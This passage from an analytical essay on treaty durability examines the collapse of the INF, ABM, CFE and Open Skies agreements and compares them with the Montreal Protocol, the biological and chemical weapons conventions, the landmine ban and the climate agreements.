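Putin proposed a moratorium in 2019, promising not to place missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones arrived there. The United States and its allies rejected it because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 he also offered mutual inspections, which would have let NATO check Kaliningrad for 9M729s and let Russia examine the launchers in Romania and Poland. This was similar to the exchange Washington had rejected in January 2019. By January 2022 the United States was willing to discuss limits on such missiles, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

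On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. In a statement carried by the state news agency TASS, the ministry blamed the movement of American missiles towards deployment in Europe and Asia. Liang notes that it cited the Typhon's presence in the Philippines and at exercises in Australia.

Russia had already fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* (Terajima, 2026) reports that Russia has used the missile at least twice more, without nuclear warheads and with little damage. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) puts the missile's range at around 3,500 kilometres and identifies a former airfield near the Russian border as its likely base.

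The Oreshnik's origins also show a gap in the treaty. American officials say that Russia developed it from the RS-26, a missile it had tested while the treaty was in force. The treaty measured a ballistic missile's range by its longest test flight. The RS-26 had once flown about 5,800 kilometres, just over the upper limit, so it counted as a permitted long-range missile. The United States never declared it a violation, even though Russia also tested it at about 2,000 kilometres.

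American deployments have grown in Asia and stalled in Europe. In February, Gomez's *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm* (2026) reported plans for more launchers in the Philippines. After a September exercise in Japan, the United States was due to keep a Typhon missile launcher indefinitely at Kadena Air Base on Okinawa, within range of mainland China (DeCamp's *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher* (2026)). Russia demanded its removal from Japan (The Insider's *Russia demands removal of of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026)). China also protested, calling the Typhon a "strategic offensive weapon" (Global Times' *Japan’s deployment of Typhon missile system another example of Japan’s accelerated remilitarization* (2026)), although it has never accepted limits on its own missiles of this kind.

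The Trump administration has effectively shelved a 2024 plan to station Typhons in Germany (Höller, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*, 2026). One reported reason is that the Pentagon feared provoking Russia (ntv, *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?*, 2026). Seven years after the United States left the treaty over a Russian missile, Russia has more missiles of the banned ranges in Europe, and the United States still has none permanently based on land there.

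### When a breach is fatal

Treaties can survive serious cheating. Egel and Vaynman cite two Soviet cases from the 1970s and 1980s. The Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the ABM Treaty prohibited. It also broke the SALT II agreement on long-range weapons by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. Egel and Vaynman argue that neither breach ended the agreement it violated, and that the United States and the Soviet Union went on to negotiate the INF Treaty while both disputes were still open.

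They are right about the ABM Treaty, but SALT II is a poor example. It never entered into force, and in 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would stop observing its limits.

Unlike the 9M729, which was mobile and easy to hide, the radar was an enormous building that satellites could photograph, so the argument was about its purpose rather than its existence. It had also never gone into operation, which made it easier to give up. In 1989 a Soviet government that wanted new agreements with Washington admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. By 2019, Russia had reportedly deployed four battalions of the 9M729. Admitting that violation would have meant scrapping a working weapon to preserve a treaty that Russia had wanted for more than a decade to leave.

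Whether the other party stays depends on what it would still get from the treaty. Egel and Vaynman argue that Open Skies was worth keeping despite Russia's restrictions, because the flights still produced information, including about Russian activity around Ukraine in 2014. The INF Treaty no longer produced much information of this kind, since its inspections had ended in 2001. But it may still have delayed Russia's deployment of the 9M729 missile. Gottemoeller told Congress in December 2015 that Russia had not deployed the missile because doing so would confirm to the world that it was cheating. Russia apparently started deploying it a year later.

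## Adapting to new technology and shifts of power: the ABM and CFE treaties

The INF Treaty ended over cheating, but the ABM Treaty ended because the United States had come to want defences that it banned. The CFE Treaty's limits assumed two military blocs, and one of them dissolved within a year of signature. In the 1990s the parties to each treaty negotiated updates, but the main ones never took effect.

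### Why vulnerability suited both sides in 1972

Missile defences give a rival a reason to build more missiles, even though they only stop incoming weapons. Suppose that, to deter an attack, each superpower wants to be sure 200 of its warheads would reach the other. Without defences, 200 surviving warheads are enough. If each side then builds 300 interceptors that stop one warhead apiece, each needs 500 surviving warheads. Both have then paid for 300 interceptors and 300 extra warheads but are as vulnerable as before.

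These numbers are invented, but many officials reasoned this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains that these officials expected neither side to limit its missiles while the other built widespread defences. The two countries therefore signed the ABM Treaty together with a temporary freeze on missile launchers. The treaty allowed each country to defend two sites, its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

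Giving up missile defences was also easy because they didn't work well. Krepon (2021), an American arms control analyst, calls the technology of the time "utterly inadequate" and says the Pentagon preferred to spend its money on offensive weapons. All but two US senators supported the ABM treaty.

Some American supporters of the ABM Treaty never meant it to be permanent. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) traces the treaty to a bargain inside the Nixon administration. The State Department and the arms control agency thought missile defences were dangerous whoever built them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that America's lead in electronics would eventually let it build much better defences than the Soviet Union could. They proposed a system with 12 sites, but in August 1969 its first phase passed the Senate only with the vice president's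 tie-breaking vote.

Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the remaining sites, so they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more sites, they sought four American sites for every Soviet one, which the Soviet negotiators rejected. They did secure the right to keep testing some defences and researching others. The American side also insisted on an exit clause, which the Soviet delegates considered unnecessary.

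### The dispute over lasers in space

In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, including lasers and other weapons in space. The ABM Treaty seemed to rule out most of this. Article V, reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

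In October 1985 the administration announced a new reading of the treaty, later known as the broad interpretation. Article II described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The administration argued that Article V therefore covered only those 1972 technologies. A separate provision, Agreed Statement D, required the two countries to discuss limits on future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If that was the only rule for lasers, each country could develop and test them in space until the two agreed otherwise.

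Under the narrow interpretation, Article V banned all space-based defences, whatever their technology. Agreed Statement D applied only to new kinds of fixed, land-based systems, the only type the treaty allowed.

The narrow reading makes better sense of the treaty's purpose. According to a commentary on the treaty reproduced by Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace organisation, the two sides banned sea-, air- and space-based systems to reduce "the pressures of technological change". A ban on existing technology alone would hardly have done that. Maurer is more cautious and calls the negotiating record ambiguous.

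Congress refused to fund tests that would violate the narrow reading, and the Reagan administration kept to it in practice while insisting that the broad reading was legally correct. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. The dispute did little damage, largely because the new weapons were not ready to test. The 1972 negotiators had foreseen new technology, but their provision for it only required the parties to discuss it.

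### The agreements of 1997

The next problem came from defences against shorter-range missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia. American Patriot interceptors had limited success against them, and the United States wanted something better. The ABM Treaty did not limit defences against shorter-range missiles, but it forbade giving them the ability to stop long-range ones and never defined where that ability began.

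In September 1997, after almost four years of talks, the United States and Russia agreed on separate rules for slower and faster missile interceptors. Those slower than 3 kilometres per second would be legal as long as tests used targets no faster than 5 kilometres per second, with ranges of no more than 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors would face the same test limits and could not be based in space. But each country would decide for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty, so the two could still disagree about the most advanced defences.

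A second agreement named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Russia had a practical reason to include its neighbours. After 1991 several Soviet radars were outside Russia, and Russia was building another in Belarus, but the treaty required new warning radars to be on the edge of a party's own territory and banned transfers of missile defence equipment to other countries.

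Many members of Congress disliked the succession agreement. Some argued that the ABM Treaty had lost its legal force when the Soviet Union dissolved, and that the agreement would revive it. Others worried that future amendments would need the consent of four governments instead of one. The Clinton administration said the agreement didn't need the Senate's approval, but the Senate required the administration to submit it as a condition of approving a change to the CFE Treaty.

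Each government then waited for the other. Clinton would not send the 1997 agreements to the Senate until Russia's parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut long-range nuclear forces and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. *Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf, 2003) records that the parliament approved START II in April 2000, but on the condition that Russia not complete ratification until the United States had approved the 1997 agreements. Clinton still did not submit them. The Senate's Republican majority had rejected a nuclear test ban in October 1999 and would probably have rejected these agreements too.

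By then the 1997 agreements were no longer enough for the United States anyway. North Korea had launched a rocket over Japan in August 1998. Clinton was asking Russia for a further amendment to allow a limited defence of the whole United States, but Russia refused.

### Why the United States left

President George W. Bush repeatedly proposed that the two countries abandon the treaty together rather than amend it again. When Russia declined, he gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. The American note, printed in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states and terrorist groups and the development of long-range missiles by several countries. Bush also argued that day that Russia was no longer an enemy, so the two countries did not need to keep the peace by threatening to destroy each other.

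Terrorism was a weak justification, because the attackers of 11 September had hijacked airliners, which a missile defence could not have stopped. Krepon writes that Bush was already determined to leave the treaty, and that the attacks let him do so without political damage at home. The concern about missiles was better founded, since North Korea was trying to build ones that could reach the United States.

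The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty Threatens US and International Security* warned of new arms races, including in space, and of damage to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A much later opinion article, The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration*, attributes the US withdrawal mainly to the needs of the American arms industry but offers no evidence for this.

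Russia's immediate response was mild. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which could penetrate any missile defence. He also asked for a binding agreement to cut each side's warheads to between 1,500 and 2,200. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed his statement and agreed that Russia was in no danger.

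The incentives had changed since 1972, when the United States could expect the Soviet Union to answer any defence with more missiles, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. By 2001 Russia could not afford to do this. Trenin (2020), then director of the Carnegie Moscow Center, describes the country as "lying flat on its back". Interceptor technology had also improved, and the United States now worried about countries with a handful of missiles, against which a small defence might work. Maurer concludes that the withdrawal was what supporters like Laird had planned for, since the treaty had held back Soviet defences until the United States was ready to build its own.

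### What the exit cost

After the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect in June 2002, Russia announced that it would not abide by START II and would keep its large multiple-warhead missiles. According to Woolf, these included about 138 SS-18s with ten warheads each, which Russia planned to retain until at least 2015. But the new treaty signed that May committed each country to reduce its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, so the total fell even though Russia kept its most worrying missiles. Krepon calls the withdrawal's immediate effect "negligible", partly because the first American interceptors had technical problems.

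Russia attributes larger consequences to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons designed to evade missile defences, including Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres at very high speed, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He described them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal and said that Washington had ignored years of warnings. China has long cited American missile defence as a reason for improving its nuclear forces.

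American officials replied that their defences were not aimed at Russia and could not stop a Russian attack. There is evidence for the second claim. In 2018 the United States had 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, while Russia had around 1,500 deployed warheads. The interceptors had also missed in nearly half of their tests. Some of the Russian projects also grew out of Soviet research from the 1980s, when the ABM Treaty was in force.

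Russia's better argument is that without a treaty, 44 interceptors could become thousands, and Russia would have to prepare early because new missiles take decades to develop. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defence of the whole United States that would include interceptors in space, which Article V of the ABM Treaty had banned. Russian planners in 2002 could not have ruled out such a defence.

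The effect of the US exit on relations with Russia is harder to judge. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official on the US National Security Council, told Time that after the exit, Russia no longer saw the United States as a partner. Krepon links the exit to Russia's later violation of the INF Treaty, reasoning that Putin thought he could also play by his own rules. But Krepon gives at least as much weight to NATO's expansion. The two countries also signed New START in 2010, eight years after the ABM Treaty ended. The exit probably added to Russian distrust, but Russia had too many other grievances for anyone to measure how much.

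### Equal limits for two blocs

The CFE Treaty dealt with the fear of a sudden land invasion. In November 1990 the Warsaw Pact countries had about 33,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and NATO had about 25,000. The treaty set equal ceilings for both blocs in that area and capped the share any one country could hold.

| Weapon | Limit for each bloc | Limit for any one country |
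|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December, before the CFE treaty had entered into force. In May 1992 eight former Soviet republics met in Tashkent and divided the Soviet allowance, with Russia taking about half of the tank allowance. The parties then carried out the cuts, and most of the 60,000 weapons they destroyed by the mid-1990s had belonged to the former Eastern bloc. The Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals before signing, so the treaty's limits did not cover them.

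The CFE Treaty kept its two groups even as members of the Eastern group joined NATO. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999, their weapons still counted towards the Eastern group's ceilings. Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004. By then, the treaty, which was meant to guarantee equality, allowed NATO members about 26,000 tanks in the treaty area and Russia about 6,400, though NATO members had far fewer than they were allowed and were reducing their armies. The treaty set no limits on forces stationed in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which also joined NATO in 2004 but had never joined the treaty.

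### The flank limits

The treaty also set lower limits for the northern and southern edges of Europe, which negotiators called the flanks. Norway and Turkey wanted these limits so that the Soviet Union could not take the forces it withdrew from central Europe and move them to the Norwegian and Turkish borders.

These limits came to restrict where Russia could put its army inside its own country. The flank zone included the military districts around Leningrad and in the North Caucasus, which together made up about half of Russia's European territory. Russia could keep only 700 tanks and 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units there. In December 1994 it sent its army into Chechnya, in the North Caucasus, and it was still over the limits when they took effect in November 1995.

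In May 1996 the other parties agreed to change the rule by shrinking the flank zone, and they gave Russia until 1999 to comply with higher limits for the original area. The change took effect in 1997, after every party had approved it. The US Senate attached its condition about the ABM Treaty to its approval. Russia broke the flank limits again when it went back to war in Chechnya in 1999, but the 1996 agreement shows that the CFE parties could amend their treaty when they all wanted to.

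### The adapted treaty

In November 1999 the parties signed a much larger revision in Istanbul. It replaced the bloc limits with a ceiling for each country's own forces and a second ceiling for all forces on its territory, including foreign ones. Poland's tanks would therefore count toward Poland's own ceiling, and the second ceiling would limit how many tanks other NATO members could station there. New countries could join, which would have allowed the Baltic states to accept limits. The revision kept special limits on the flanks but made them easier for Russia to meet.

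The adapted CFE treaty needed ratification by all 30 parties, but only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified it. At the summit where it was signed, Russia had also promised to remove its troops from Moldova by the end of 2002 and to close some of its bases in Georgia. NATO members refused to ratify the treaty until Russia kept these promises. They argued that the treaty required a host country's consent to foreign troops, and neither Georgia nor Moldova consented to the Russian forces there. Russia replied that the promises were political commitments separate from the treaty.

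NATO's pressure may have had some effect, since Russia had left its main bases in Georgia by November 2007. But Russia still had soldiers in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, and at Gudauta in Abkhazia. If NATO members had ratified the revised treaty anyway, they would have accepted foreign troops on the territory of two parties against those parties' will. Their refusal left Russia under the old limits, with no prospect of the revision it had already ratified taking effect.

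In April 2007 President Putin announced that Russia would stop observing the CFE Treaty until all NATO countries had ratified the new version. He complained about the delay and about American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, which the ABM Treaty would have prohibited. An emergency conference in Vienna that June failed, and the suspension took effect on 12 December, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia stopped sharing data and accepting inspections.

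The war in Georgia in August 2008 ended any remaining chance of a compromise. After Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states, it was unlikely to ask Georgia's permission to keep troops in either region.

When Russia finally withdrew in November 2023, its foreign ministry said the treaty had "become history for Russia once and for all", according to Time. The allies suspended the treaty a month later, which freed them from limits that most of them were well below.

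The treaty would probably have collapsed even if NATO had ratified the revision. Ratification would have removed Russia's strongest complaint and might have kept inspectors in Russia for some years. But Putin also wanted more freedom to move his forces, according to Krepon, and the adapted treaty would still have restricted them in the south. A government prepared to invade Ukraine in 2022 would probably not have kept to those limits.

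### How the Montreal Protocol's parties tighten its limits

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change many of its limits without asking each country to ratify the result. The procedure, called adjustment, covers chemicals that the treaty already controls. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* sets out how it works:

1. The secretariat sends a proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Expert assessments must support the change.
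2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the proposal. It must include a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every party, normally six months after the treaty's depositary sends it out.

Suppose 110 developing and 40 industrial countries vote. A proposal needs at least 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from industrial ones. The developing countries have enough votes to reach two-thirds alone, but they can't impose a change that most industrial countries oppose. Under the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest consumers more protection. The parties changed this in 1990, while trying to persuade China and India to join.

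The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes adopted at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The 1987 text required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. In 2007 they moved developing countries' main deadline for ending the use of HCFCs, less harmful substitutes for CFCs, from 2040 to 2030.

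Adjustments can also loosen controls. In 2018 the parties allowed some continued use of HCFCs, for purposes they consider essential and for servicing certain existing equipment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*.

The parties have apparently never had to use the two-thirds vote. *The Montreal Protocol's Quiet Power (And What It Could Do Next)*, by the climate organisation SilverLining, describes them as deciding by unanimous consensus. The voting rule may still matter, because a government that opposes a change knows the others could adopt it anyway, and so has a reason to bargain over the details instead of refusing.

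### Kigali and the limits of adjustment

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A country that joins the treaty knows which chemicals and industries it is agreeing to regulate, and an adjustment changes only how fast it must act. A new chemical may affect a different industry or one that is still growing, so each government gets to decide again. There have been five amendments, and 197 parties had ratified each of the first four by November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

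The fifth, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, commits the parties to reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which strongly warm the climate. Manufacturers had adopted HFCs to replace the CFCs and HCFCs that the treaty restricted, and by 2016 consumption of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The parties negotiated for seven years before agreeing to the amendment.

The schedules vary with countries' circumstances. Most industrial countries began cutting their use in 2019 and must reduce it by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut it by 80 per cent. A smaller group that includes India and the Gulf states starts in 2028 and must cut by 85 per cent by 2047.

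allAfrica reports that by November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment. The five African countries that had not were Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. The Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. That is only one year of decline, and the largest cuts are still to come.

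An adjustment can't fix everything either. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties failed at their November 2026 meeting to agree on arrangements for new stations to monitor controlled gases in the air, or on stronger action against illegal trade. Better monitoring and enforcement may matter more than another change of dates, because weak monitoring let the illegal CFC-11 production go unnoticed.

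### Why arms control has no such rule

Part of the answer is that majority voting has the same effect as requiring unanimity in a treaty with two parties. If the United States and Russia each have one vote, either can block any change to the ABM Treaty.

The CFE Treaty had enough parties to make decisions by majority vote, but Russia could never have accepted that, because its opponents could have lowered its tank limits without its consent. By 2004, 22 of the 30 parties, more than two-thirds, belonged to NATO. A double majority like Montreal's would not have protected Russia either, because six of the 14 countries in the old Eastern group had joined NATO, and with Georgia and Moldova they would have had eight votes, a majority of that group.

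Losing a vote also does a country less harm under the Montreal Protocol. A country that has to give up a chemical five years early pays for new equipment, and can get help from the Multilateral Fund if it is poor, but it is in no more danger from its neighbours. A country that has to give up tanks may be weaker for as long as its rival keeps its own, and no fund can compensate it for losing a war. The Protocol's expert panels can also advise whether a substitute chemical works, while no comparable panel could tell Russia how many tanks it needs in the Caucasus.

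Arms control parties have accepted majority decisions on narrower questions, such as the extension of the NPT in 1995, but that decision could only prolong the parties' existing promises. Changing those promises requires an amendment, which a majority of all parties must approve, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. The amendment then binds only the states that ratify it.

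A treaty can survive without an easy amendment procedure. The NPT has lasted even though its parties have never amended it, and the Additional Protocol strengthened inspections without changing the treaty. The Antarctic Treaty has also lasted, although its parties need consensus for new rules and had to negotiate the Madrid Protocol as a separate agreement.

Adapting a treaty can still determine whether it does its job. If the parties to the Montreal Protocol had never tightened the 1987 limits, industrial countries could still be using half as many CFCs as they did in 1986, and chlorine could have continued to build up in the atmosphere even if every party complied.

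## Testing the explanations on other treaties

Each explanation so far fits at least one of the seven treaties, but the seven are a poor sample for choosing among the explanations. Comparing them means looking for differences between three treaties that lasted and four that failed, when the outcomes are already known. Any seven treaties differ in many ways, so such a search will often find a pattern by chance.

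Suppose someone scored the seven treaties on a yes-or-no feature by tossing a coin for each one. Of the 128 possible results, two separate the survivors from the failures perfectly and another 14 do so with one exception, so the chance of a fit at least that good is 16 in 128, or one in eight. With five features scored this way, the chance that at least one fits that well is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49 per cent.

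The four failures are also close to a single case, because all of them depended on relations between Washington and Moscow. In a 2021 brief for CSBA, a Washington research institute, former American defence official Eric Edelman names the long decline in those relations as one of the main reasons the "golden era" of arms control from 1988 to 1998 ended. If the two countries had stayed on good terms, some of the four treaties might have survived with the same exit clauses and inspectors.

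The seven may also wrongly suggest that states leave security treaties more readily than others. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen's 2022 dissertation, identified more than 4,800 withdrawals from treaties registered between 1919 and 2019. States left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security treaties.

### Scoring the seven

The table rates each treaty on five factors. "Gain from leaving" means the gain to a state whose exit or cheating could wreck the treaty.

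| Treaty | Exit terms | Verification | Gain from leaving | Rivals outside the limits | Ability to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Very hard | Light | Low | None that matter | Medium: new agreements by consensus |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Easy | Strong, for non-nuclear states | Low for most, high for a few | Yes: India, Israel, Pakistan and now North Korea | Medium: text never amended, inspections strengthened |
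| Montreal Protocol | Easy | Weak | Negative, because of lost trade | None | High |
| ABM Treaty | Easy | Medium: satellites | High for the US by 2001 | Yes: North Korea and others | Low |
| INF Treaty | Easy | Strong until 2001, then weaker | High for Russia, later for the US | Yes: China and others | Low |
| CFE Treaty | Easy | Strong | High for Russia | A few: the Baltic states | Medium: one limit changed, main revision failed |
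| Open Skies | Easy | Strong | Low for the US, higher for Russia once the US had left | None until the US left | Low |

Exit terms don't explain why some of these treaties lasted, since two of the three that did are as easy to leave as the ones that collapsed. Verification doesn't explain it either, since the treaties that collapsed had more of it on average.

Rivals that were not bound by the limits help explain the end of the ABM and INF treaties. But the NPT has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it, and Open Skies had no important outsider when the United States decided to leave. Montreal stands out for its ability to adapt, but the NPT and the Antarctic Treaty are not clearly more adaptable than the CFE Treaty, whose parties changed their flank limits.

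Of the explanations, the gain from leaving fits the other treaties best. It fits less well only for Open Skies, which the United States left without gaining much. American officials seem to have thought they were not losing much either, so the decision to leave probably depends on how the gains compare with the losses.

This result is partly circular, because it is easy to decide that a state had much to gain from leaving once it has left. For three of the failures, some evidence predates the exit. Russia's defence minister was asking about a way out of the INF Treaty in 2005, Clinton was seeking permission for a national missile defence before Bush took office, and Russia complained about the CFE limits for years before suspending the treaty. The evidence for Open Skies is thinner. A better test is whether the same factor predicts what happened to treaties outside the seven.

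### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Its supreme-interests clause is almost the same as the NPT's, with the same three months' notice for withdrawal, and it has no inspectors. Yet nearly every state belongs to it, and none has withdrawn. This suggests that neither easy exit nor weak verification is enough to make a treaty collapse.

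The Soviet Union was a leading member of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it violated the treaty on a huge scale, expanding its biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Other governments learned how large the programme was only after scientists began to defect in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points to the convention's lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports. It also notes that the United States later rejected a proposed verification method because the method might expose companies' secrets.

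The convention kept its members because they had little to gain from leaving. Most governments did not want these weapons, and the United States had renounced its own in 1969, before the treaty existed. The Soviet Union did want them, but it had no reason to leave, since nobody could inspect its programme and withdrawing would have drawn attention to it. A low number of withdrawals is therefore weak evidence of compliance when cheating is easy.

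The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a useful comparison because it covers a similar kind of weapon but has inspectors. It also has nearly universal membership and suffered a grave violation, when Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The response was different. The convention's own organisation investigated, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of Syria's rights. Inspection did not stop Syria, but the convention gave the other parties an agreed account of the facts and a penalty short of ending the treaty, both of which the INF Treaty lacked.

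### Battleships

The explanations can also be tested on the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a failure that did not involve Moscow. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of each country's battleships. Japan accepted 315,000 tons, against 525,000 each for the United States and Britain. Because battleships are hard to hide, the parties could largely check one another without inspectors.

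The treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and then continue unless a party gave two years' notice, which would end it for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934. By then it had invaded Manchuria, left the League of Nations and begun to demand a fleet equal to the American and British ones.

The naval treaty scored well on most of the factors in the table. Its notice period was as long as the Antarctic Treaty's, and its parties adapted it in 1930 by extending the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It still ended, because Japan, one of the three main naval powers, no longer accepted an inferior position. The notice period gave the others time to prepare but did not change what Japan wanted.

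### The landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel landmines. Five of its 166 parties left in 2025 and early 2026, more than any humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost before. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that all five gave their six months' notice between June and August 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left by the end of that year, and Finland followed in January 2026. Poland left on 20 February 2026, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines*.

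According to Lehto (2025), in *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*, all five countries that left the ban border Russia and said they were leaving because of the growing military danger from it. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, point out that these countries had joined even though Russia, China and the United States stayed outside, from Lithuania in 2003 to Finland and Poland in 2012. Having an armed rival outside the treaty was therefore not enough to stop them from joining or to make them leave. They left once the invasion of Ukraine convinced them that they might have to fight Russia.

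Even then, the danger alone did not determine whether a country left. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in. Most other parties are far from Russia and have little use for mines, so the exits did not change their reasons for staying. Two countries, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, joined in 2025. The convention's president says that new ratifications have offset the departures, but these two are fewer than the five that left and have less military importance.

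The convention does not let a country complete a withdrawal while it is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. At their meeting that December, the other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. They expressed only "regret" about the five lawful withdrawals, and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, called that wording too weak.

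Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes this to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five exits can hardly have contributed to that figure, since the first took effect in the last days of the year. Any effect on casualties would appear later, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland all plan to make mines again.

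### Kyoto and Paris

The climate agreements test whether environmental treaties last simply because they are environmental. Like the Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 dealt with pollution that harms every country, set binding limits for industrial countries and asked less of poorer ones.

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol entered into force without the United States in 2005. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. Japan and Russia remained parties but refused to take on new targets after 2012. The protocol is still legally in force, but it has had no emissions targets in effect since the last set ended in 2020.

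Kyoto had no trade restrictions to penalize countries that stayed out. Cutting fossil fuel use was also much more expensive than replacing CFCs, and no company could sell a ready substitute for most of it. Countries could free-ride by leaving or refusing new targets, as Barrett's model predicts. This suggests that Montreal lasted because of its incentives and the nature of the chemicals it controlled, rather than its subject.

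The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement dealt with the problem by requiring less of countries, which set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. The United States has left twice, in November 2020 and January 2026. After the first exit, the other parties stayed. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021), a working paper by a political scientist in Munich, says they even deepened the agreement's provisions. Members have little reason to leave an agreement that lets them choose their own obligations, so the survival of Paris is weak evidence that it restrains anyone.

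Heinkelmann-Wild is less confident about the second exit. In the LMU interview *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test, what's sustaining them* (2025), he says European governments have done less this time to fill the gap the United States leaves in international bodies. He blames right-wing populism, the effects of the pandemic and the threat from Russia, which makes Europe afraid to provoke the United States, its main protector.

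### What larger studies add

Larger samples of treaties reduce the risk of reading too much into a few famous cases, but no available sample measures exactly what is needed to test these explanations.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight. Wan, Tefera and colleagues did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026, using a database at Uppsala University. In their top category, an outside body or inspectors can confirm what states report. The next category covers agreements under which states only report on themselves, and the one below it covers agreements that provide only for consultation. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with verification, the 2000s none and the 2010s two, including New START.

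These counts show how states write agreements, but they don't measure how long the agreements last. Wan and colleagues argue that nothing slows the collapse of treaties without enforcement, but they did not compare how long the four types lasted. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, has lasted longer than many agreements that do. Their top category is also loosely defined, since it includes the INF Treaty, whose parties inspected each other.

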